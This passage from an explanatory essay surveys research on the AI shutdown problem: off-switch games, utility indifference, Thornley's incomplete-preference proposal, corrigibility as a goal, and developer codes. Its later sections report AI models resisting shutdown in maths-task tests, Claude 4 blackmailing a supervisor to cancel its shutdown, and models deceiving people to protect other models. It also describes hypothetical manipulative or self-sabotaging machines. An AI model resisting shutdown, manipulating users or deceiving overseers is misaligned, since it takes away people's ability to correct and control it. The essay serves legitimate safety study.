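#### How far uncertainty helps

The theorem depends on a very strict standard as well as on uncertainty. Suppose Alice asks Rob to stop, and Rob is 99.9% sure that she is mistaken. Continuing is worth 10 if she is mistaken and −100 if she isn't, or about 9.9 on average. A machine that maximises average utility, like the one in the off-switch game, continues. A shutdown aligned machine stops, because a 0.1% chance of being on when it should be off is too high.

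Designers would therefore have to give the machine that standard, since goal uncertainty doesn't supply it. They would also have to keep (c) true. If Alice never makes an unnecessary request, (c) holds even for a machine that knows everything about her, because every request indicates that stopping is at least as good as continuing. If she sometimes makes mistakes, a fully updated machine may learn to recognise them, and the theorem then gives it no reason to obey those requests.

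### When the human's wishes change

The two chatbots that average 0.5 differ in what happens when people change. Carey and Everitt call a machine non-obstructive if, for every change in a given range, people do at least as well with the machine as they would by switching it off. Each change can alter both what people want and how they behave. For example, someone who comes to enjoy the chatbot may stop asking it to shut down.

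Now suppose a user cares only about getting their own way, so the outcome is worth 1 if the chatbot does as they ask and −1 if it doesn't. A chatbot that respects and obeys the user scores 1, one that manipulates the user and does the opposite of what they ask scores −1, and one that always shuts down averages 0, because half the requests are to stop. A user might also learn to see through the manipulation and ask for what they really want. The manipulative chatbot would still do the opposite, so its average would fall from 0.5 to −0.5.

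A machine in an assistance game can behave like this too. In another of Carey and Everitt's examples, a user has one of three equally likely preferences. Manipulating the user brings a small bonus but distorts the user's report of their preference. The machine can undo the distortion if it knows how the user reacts to manipulation, so it manipulates and expects a utility slightly above 2/3. If it is wrong about how this user reacts, it gets −2/3. A machine that leaves the user alone and does as they ask gets 2/3 whether or not it can predict those reactions.

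Carey and Everitt prove that a machine is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance. The machine must be perfectly obedient because, if it would ignore even one request in a million, that one act of disobedience would be so bad for some possible person that they would have done better to switch the machine off. The same argument applies to a lapse in vigilance.

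The test is demanding because it covers every utility function anyone could have. A designer who considered only plausible wishes could tolerate rare lapses that do little harm. But the test is also too easy in one way, because it compares running the machine only with switching it off, so the scheduling machine with the unreadable records passes. It also leaves out changes that make people less attentive.

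*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, in general, neither corrigibility nor net benefit implies the other. The chatbot that manipulates its users and does the opposite of what they ask benefits them without being corrigible. A perfectly obedient machine can still do a lot of damage while its user is asleep and cannot tell it to stop.

### Needing the utility function after all

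Carey and Everitt propose building a shutdown instructable machine by letting it pursue any reward, with obedience, vigilance and the caution condition as constraints. This works by definition if any policy satisfies all three. But vigilance and the caution condition both refer to U, the human's true utility function, so applying them directly would require giving the machine the function it was supposed to be uncertain about.

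Carey and Everitt raise this objection themselves. If designers had the true utility function, they could tell the machine to maximise it and instructions would be much less useful, but if their function were wrong, the constraints would be wrong too. For example, the machine with the sign error could talk people out of objecting to the bold plan and still calculate that they were vigilant.

To check vigilance, the machine doesn't need to know all of U, only whether stopping would be better in each situation. That is much less to know, but in the off-switch game, harm means acting when stopping would be better. So a machine that was meant to avoid harm without being able to recognise it would have to recognise harm to check that its user could.

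#### Substitutes for vigilance

Carey and Everitt suggest several methods that don't require anyone to write down U. AI advisers could debate a plan in front of the human. Designers could also train the machine to describe the consequences of its plans, with interpretability tools to detect lies and indifference methods to remove its incentive to lie.

These methods avoid the circularity because the human still makes the judgement and the utility function stays in the human's head. But they only make the human more likely to judge well, and the definition requires certainty. Carey and Everitt expect some of the methods to fall short for this reason.

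Falling slightly short need not be a disaster. Suppose the human wrongly stays silent in 1% of situations, and each lapse makes the outcome 50 points worse than stopping would. The guaranteed average then drops by only 0.5 points. If a lapse could make the outcome 50 million points worse, the average would drop by 500,000. Lapses may also become more common once the machine is optimising, because in looking for the highest reward its overseers will allow, it is likely to find plans they misjudge.

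#### Substitutes for caution

For the caution condition, they suggest side-effect measures such as attainable utility preservation. The idea is sensible, because people can usually cope without a machine that has changed very little. But these measures track what the machine can still do, and the caution condition is about how people would manage without it. The scheduling machine might move the hospital's records to its own format. If it can convert them back at any time, the move hardly affects its abilities, so the penalty may be close to zero, even though the hospital can't convert them back once the machine is off.

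#### Exceptions to the duty to shut down

Designers could also specify in advance when the machine has to obey. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) requires the machine to shut down only in specified circumstances, because the desirable behaviour may vary with the circumstances. It also drops the usual requirement that a machine not try to cause its own shutdown, since a machine whose actions would lead to catastrophe might be right to encourage people to stop it.

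The wording of an exception affects who judges whether it applies. A surgeon can check whether a machine has met the condition "finish closing the wound first", but "unless shutdown would do more harm than good" leaves the machine to decide whether it should shut down at all. Some exceptions may be justified, and Carey and Everitt accept that users may make harmful requests which designers should prevent a machine from following. But each exception that the machine interprets for itself also gives it a possible excuse to stay on.

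### What "off" means

The definition of obedience doesn't mention the human's utility function, but the machine does need to know what counts as shutting down. For a simple device, pulling the plug is enough. Carey and Everitt point out that this may be dangerous if the machine runs an electricity network, and ineffective if it has outsourced its work to other agents. Ideally, they write, the machine should stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user.

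Those two aims can conflict. Suppose a machine is balancing supply and demand on a power grid. If it stops at once, the power goes out, which is worth −500. If it spends 20 minutes handing over to human operators, nobody notices, which is worth 0. The machine fails the caution condition if "off" means an immediate stop and meets it if "off" means a completed handover. The definition of "off" also affects what the operators should do. If they discover a fault worth −50, they should tolerate it in the first case and request shutdown in the second.

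Delegation makes it harder to shut a machine down completely. In Carey and Everitt's model, a machine counts as off only when all its subagents are off too. If it has 100 subagents and each has an independent 99% chance of stopping when told, there is only a 37% chance that they all stop. Obedience therefore depends partly on what the machine did long before anyone asked it to shut down. If it has already created subagents that won't stop, it is disobedient even if it tries to comply.

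It is also unclear how far "influence on the world" extends. A copy that continues the task clearly counts. But an email the machine sent yesterday or a contractor it hired will also go on having effects, and shutdown can't mean undoing all of them. A workable rule might be that nothing may keep pursuing the task on the machine's behalf, and that the machine may delegate only to agents that will stop when it does and pass the shutdown request on to any agents of their own.

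A handover also requires the machine to keep acting after the shutdown request, so somebody has to decide when it has finished. If the machine decides, it can always find something else to stabilise. The grid's operators could instead write and rehearse the procedure beforehand, then cut the machine's power after 30 minutes whether or not it signals that it is ready. They would have to judge in advance how much harm a late handover or an early cut-off could do, but the machine would not have to judge this during the shutdown.

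## Accepting shutdown without judging whether it is appropriate

Cutting the grid machine's power after 30 minutes works only while people can reach the plug. Carey's hard-coded switch had a similar weakness, because the machine could take a route that avoided it. Several researchers have therefore looked for goals that give a machine no reason to resist shutdown, even when the shutdown is a mistake by its own estimate.

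### Compensating the machine for shutdown

One such design, utility indifference, comes from Stuart Armstrong, who analysed it with Soares and colleagues in their 2015 paper on corrigibility. The machine has one utility function for its normal work, U_N, and another for shutting down, U_S. If somebody presses the button, the machine switches from the first to the second and receives a top-up:

top-up(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

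Here a is the machine's action before people decided whether to press the button. Suppose the machine expects its work to be worth 100 if nobody interferes, and shutting down to be worth 10. The top-up is then 90, so the machine expects 100 with or without a press and won't give up anything to prevent a press or to bring one about. After a press, the top-up is fixed, and the machine can do well only by shutting down properly, whether or not it believes the person who pressed the button was right.

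But a machine that is fully compensated for shutdown is indifferent to whether the shutdown works. Soares and colleagues imagine one that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose making the machinery stop safely on command would reduce the machine's utility by 1.

| Software | Value of the work if nobody presses | Value of the shutdown if somebody does | Top-up | Total after a press |
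|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops on command | 99 | 10 | 89 | 99 |
| Ignores the command | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The machine writes the software that ignores the command because 100 is more than 99 and the top-up makes up for the disaster, however large. For the same reason, a machine like this would devote no resources to preparing to hand a power grid over to human operators.

The machine may also press its own button. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. If the machine builds an arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The formula then values both cases at 10, as if pressing the button had prevented the bad luck. A machine that couldn't reach its button might commit to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that people would press the button. Soares and colleagues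 think a different way of reasoning about what would have happened might fix this. They are less hopeful about the first problem, which seems central to the method.

### Why a useful machine is rarely indifferent

*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems about machines that can tamper with their own shutdown button. The first is that a machine will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome without a press, and will try to cause a press if it prefers the outcome with one. The main conditions are that the machine plans at least one step ahead, has consistent preferences, prefers a higher chance of the outcome it favors, and has no aversion to tampering itself.

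The second theorem is that a useful machine will usually have one of these preferences. Suppose a machine can discover between zero and five facts before people shut it down, either early or late. For a given shutdown time, it prefers more facts to fewer. If it always either ranks two outcomes or treats them as exactly equal, each early outcome can tie with at most one late outcome. At most six of the 36 pairs of an early and a late outcome are then ties. In the other 30 or more, the machine has a reason to tamper with the button.

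The third theorem concerns patience. Suppose the machine thinks that finding five facts today and five tomorrow is at least as good as finding five today and then shutting down. Suppose it is also patient enough to prefer four today and eight tomorrow to five on each day. It must then prefer four and eight to five followed by shutdown, so it will give up a fact today to avoid shutdown tomorrow. The more patient it is, the more it will give up today.

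*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that in the first theorem nobody has asked the machine to stop. A dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but may still drop it when its owner says so. Similarly, a machine that would rather stay on may prefer to stop once somebody asks, because the request is evidence of danger or because the machine cares about people's wishes.

That is a good reason not to infer a catastrophe from the theorem alone. But it assumes that the machine cares about people's wishes and interprets them well, and designers wanted to avoid relying on that. Training the machine to dislike tampering has a similar problem. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) points out that a machine that avoids an early shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, while one that avoids it by doing good work is not. To tell these apart, the machine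 has to understand what people want.

### No preference about when to stop

Thornley's own proposal drops the assumption that the machine can rank any two outcomes. For example, you might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chips over plain mint. Giving each flavour a score can't represent these preferences, because pistachio would need the same score as both kinds of mint, yet mint with chips would need a higher score than plain mint.

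Thornley would train machines to treat shutdown times in this way. The machine has preferences between futures in which it shuts down at the same time, but none between futures in which it shuts down at different times, however good or bad they are. With some further conditions, this implies that it chooses the option with the highest value of

Σ u(X | l)

where u(X | l) is how well option X does if shutdown comes at time l. The sum leaves out the probability of each shutdown time, so the machine gains nothing by changing those probabilities. In this example, it can pay 1 to make an early shutdown less likely.

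| Option | Score if shutdown is early | Score if shutdown is late | Chance of early shutdown | Average | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 10 | 20 | 50% | 15 | 30 |
| Pay to delay shutdown | 9 | 19 | 10% | 18 | 28 |

A machine that maximises its average score will spend resources to delay shutdown when doing so raises that average, while Thornley's machine doesn't interfere with the off switch. This holds even if the machine is scored on the number of paperclips it makes, so the method doesn't depend on giving it good goals or respect for human judgement.

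The rule works only if resisting shutdown lowers the machine's score. If the machine could delay shutdown without lowering its score, both sums would be 30 and it would choose at random. The rule also doesn't stop the machine from building a successor that resists shutdown, if doing so improves the machine's score for every shutdown time.

Another worry is that someone could exploit such a machine by offering it a series of trades that left it worse off. This risk would give the machine a reason to complete its preferences. Thornley replies that the machine can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers think sticking to the plan is irrational, but a designer only needs it to be possible.

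#### What neutrality costs

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained machines to have these preferences. The training lowers a machine's reward when it keeps choosing the same shutdown time. Since the machine also can't see its earlier choices, its best policy is to choose at random. For example, if there are two possible times and the machine has chosen the later one twice, then with the researchers' settings, choosing it again multiplies the reward by 0.9, while switching multiplies it by 1.11.

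In one small grid world, the machine can collect a coin worth 2 before it shuts down, or press a button that gives it time to reach a coin worth 4. A neutral machine presses the button half the time and collects 3 on average, while an ordinary one collects 4. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that this loss has no upper limit. If the second coin were worth 1,000, the neutral machine would collect only 501 on average.

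Thornley argues that machines that follow the sum can still be useful, since they rarely have to choose at random outside such simple worlds. But ignoring the chance of shutdown has a drawback there too. If a flat battery counts as a shutdown, the machine in the table won't give up 1 to charge its battery, even though charging would raise its average from 15 to 18.

In new grid worlds, Cullen and colleagues' machines scored about 0.75 out of 1 for randomness. They also collected 11% to 18% more of the coins available in the time they chose than machines with ordinary training, perhaps because choosing randomly made them less likely to memorise the training worlds.

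The team later tested whether two small language models would give something up to delay shutdown. Training reduced the average probability of this choice from 62% to 30% in Qwen3-8B and from 42% to 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. These are large improvements, but a machine that was neutral in Thornley's sense would never make that choice.

### Ranking the shutdown instruction first

Benavoli and colleagues instead put the shutdown instruction above everything else. An ordinary utility function might assign one value to the task and another to being off, then add them. If the value of being off doesn't depend on whether anyone has asked for shutdown, the machine will either shut down when nobody wants it to or stay on when somebody wants it off. Making that value depend on the request helps, but a task with a higher value can still outweigh any finite value, as when obeying is worth 1,000 and the task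 is worth 1,001.

One solution uses non-Archimedean utilities, in which no amount of one good can add up to any amount of another. The machine compares its options by obedience and considers the task only to break ties, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match.

Benavoli and colleagues argue that a safe machine also needs goal uncertainty and incomplete preferences, but the strict ranking is what makes the machine stop even when it is sure that stopping is a mistake.

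Strictly ranking obedience above the task can make a machine put excessive effort into ensuring that it obeys, because even a one-in-a-billion increase in the chance of obeying would justify any amount of work. Soares and colleagues warned that a machine which had to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" would waste resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

The ranking also has to cover attempts to prevent the instruction to stop. Otherwise, a machine that would obey any instruction it received does equally well on obedience whether or not anyone tells it to stop, and its task gives it a reason to make sure that nobody does.

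### Correctability as the only goal

Max Harms proposes giving a machine only the goal of keeping its principal, a particular person or group, able to find and fix its flaws. The machine would do other work because the principal asked for it, so it would have no task of its own that could conflict with shutdown. Since stopping a machine is one way of correcting it, the machine would not have to agree that its plan was bad before it stopped.

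This goal avoids the main fault of utility indifference, which gives a machine no incentive to keep its shutdown switch working. Harms's machine would repair a broken switch. It would also have a reason not to move a hospital's records into a format only it could read, because that would make it harder for people to correct its mistakes.

The goal is hard to state precisely. Harms wants the principal to be able to correct the machine freely, which rules out manipulation, and considers manipulation a central problem in measuring correctability. Suppose the machine warns its principal that a shutdown would be risky. The warning could be useful information or a way of talking the principal out of the shutdown, and the machine has to distinguish the two. Harms thinks finding a simple, natural concept for training to aim at matters more than writing an exact formula, because a slightly wrong formula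 may distract people from a better idea. That may be sensible, but it leaves the machine to fill in the details. If the principal is malicious, nothing else in the machine's goal would restrain the machine.

### What developers write

In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to "adjust, correct, retrain, or shut down" their AI systems. Claude may object through legitimate channels and refuse to take part in work it finds seriously wrong, but it may not resist through deception, sabotage or escape. Anthropic explains its reasons and hopes Claude will agree with them, but it wants the commitment to hold even if Claude doesn't. It also encourages Claude to doubt its own judgement, but doesn't want the commitment to depend on that doubt.

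The constitution is less strict than the ranking that Benavoli and colleagues propose. It absolutely forbids Claude from clearly and substantially undermining Anthropic's oversight. In less serious cases, Claude should generally put safety before its other values but still weigh them together. The constitution also differs from Harms's proposal, since Claude is supposed to have values of its own besides correctability.

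Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown and fail a task rather than work around the rules. As THE Journal describes it, this duty doesn't depend on the model's agreement. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

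### Shutdown tests on language models

In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, asked 13 leading models to solve a series of maths problems, which each model requested one at a time with a command. Partway through, a message warned the model that requesting the next problem would shut it down. Palisade counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the user's message included an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the instruction added that it should allow shutdown even if this interfered with the task, but fell to 2% when the message stated that shutdown took priority over every other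 instruction.

Benavoli and colleagues note that most models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, which normally has more authority than the user's message. In a smaller replication published on the blog of BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, OpenAI's o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with the instruction in the system prompt.

Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* raised the possibility of a "survival drive". Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected a simpler explanation, that the models couldn't tell whether the task or the shutdown took priority. For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, they built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of five conditions. They used a stricter measure than Palisade's. They counted a run as a failure unless the model immediately made the request that would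 shut it down, even if the model only tried to save its work.

| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| Instruction to comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Shutdown has priority over everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

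In the last three conditions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs. The researchers conclude that this test provides little evidence of a survival drive, although they don't rule one out. They add that Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than their own, even in their version of the test.

### Unsure what people wanted, or unwilling

The DeepMind results suggest that the models were unsure what people wanted, but this was not the kind of uncertainty that makes a machine defer in the off-switch game. A model that didn't know whether its user cared more about maths answers or about shutdown should have treated the shutdown message as evidence of what the user wanted, and complied. In the least clear condition, Gemini complied only 7% of the time, and it complied more often as its instructions became clearer.

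One reason may be that the models didn't treat the message as an expression of somebody's wish. If a machine treats a shutdown message as a trick, it learns nothing from the message about what anyone wants. In 33% of the failures in the first condition, Gemini's reasoning included the possibility that the message was part of the puzzle. When the user had told it to comply, there were far fewer failures, but this share rose to 89%.

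A commenter on Google DeepMind's post suggested instead that the models may reason that avoiding shutdown helps them finish their task, but give priority to explicit instructions. The results fit this explanation equally well, because a clear instruction could either remove a doubt or override an aim. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the models needed only a reason to finish this particular task, not a general tendency to preserve themselves. The commenter answered that this reasoning is the problem, because it applies to almost any task.

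Confusion is least convincing as an explanation for Grok 4's resistance. It resisted in 67% of runs even after the user had told it to allow shutdown at the expense of the task, which addressed the point that was supposed to be unclear. It may still have misread the situation. A better test would give the model an easy way to ask which instruction took priority. This would help distinguish a model that was unsure from one that had already decided to finish the task, since only the unsure model would have a reason to ask.

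*Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes another experiment whose result is also hard to attribute to unclear instructions. Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

All these models date from 2025, and none of their maths tasks could have done serious harm. More recent research looks at how models respond when other models face shutdown. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reported in April that models would deceive people to prevent such a shutdown. University of California researchers quoted in Fortune (2026) suggest that the cause may be "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". If they are right, training a machine to avoid harm could make it resist shutdown,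 because it might count switching off a machine as harm.

### The case against accepting every shutdown

Some shutdowns cause harm themselves, such as cutting off a power grid or, as Soares and colleagues point out, leaving heavy machinery unattended near people. A rehearsed handover can deal with the cases designers foresee. In other cases, a machine that always stops will sometimes hurt people it could have protected.

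The person giving the order may also be malicious. A burglar, for example, could switch off a machine that monitors the alarms if it accepts every shutdown. Designers can reduce this risk by restricting access to the switch with keys, passwords or a second person's approval, which doesn't require the machine to judge anyone's reasons. These measures fail if the burglar steals the key or the authorised operator is the criminal.

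Accepting every shutdown is much less dangerous than obeying every order. A criminal who can shut a machine down but not direct it can exploit its absence but can't use its abilities. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should stop helping if it has strong evidence that somebody has stolen it, but it still shouldn't resist being shut down.

The remaining question is whether the machine would make fewer harmful mistakes than its operators. Suppose people make 1,000 shutdown requests, of which 990 are right and 10 are wrong, and all mistakes are equally harmful. A machine that always stops makes 10 mistakes. A machine that judges each request correctly 95% of the time would avoid nearly all the wrongful shutdowns but ignore about 50 good requests, doing about five times as much harm overall. At that accuracy, judging requests is worthwhile only if a wrongful shutdown does more than five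 times as much harm as ignoring a good request.

At 99.9% accuracy, the machine would make only one mistake on average, and judging whether shutdown is appropriate would be better. A machine that stops a hospital's ventilators on command might meet the five-to-one condition even with lower accuracy. But somebody has to know how accurate the machine is, and its own estimate is least reliable when it has the kind of fault that makes people want to shut it down.
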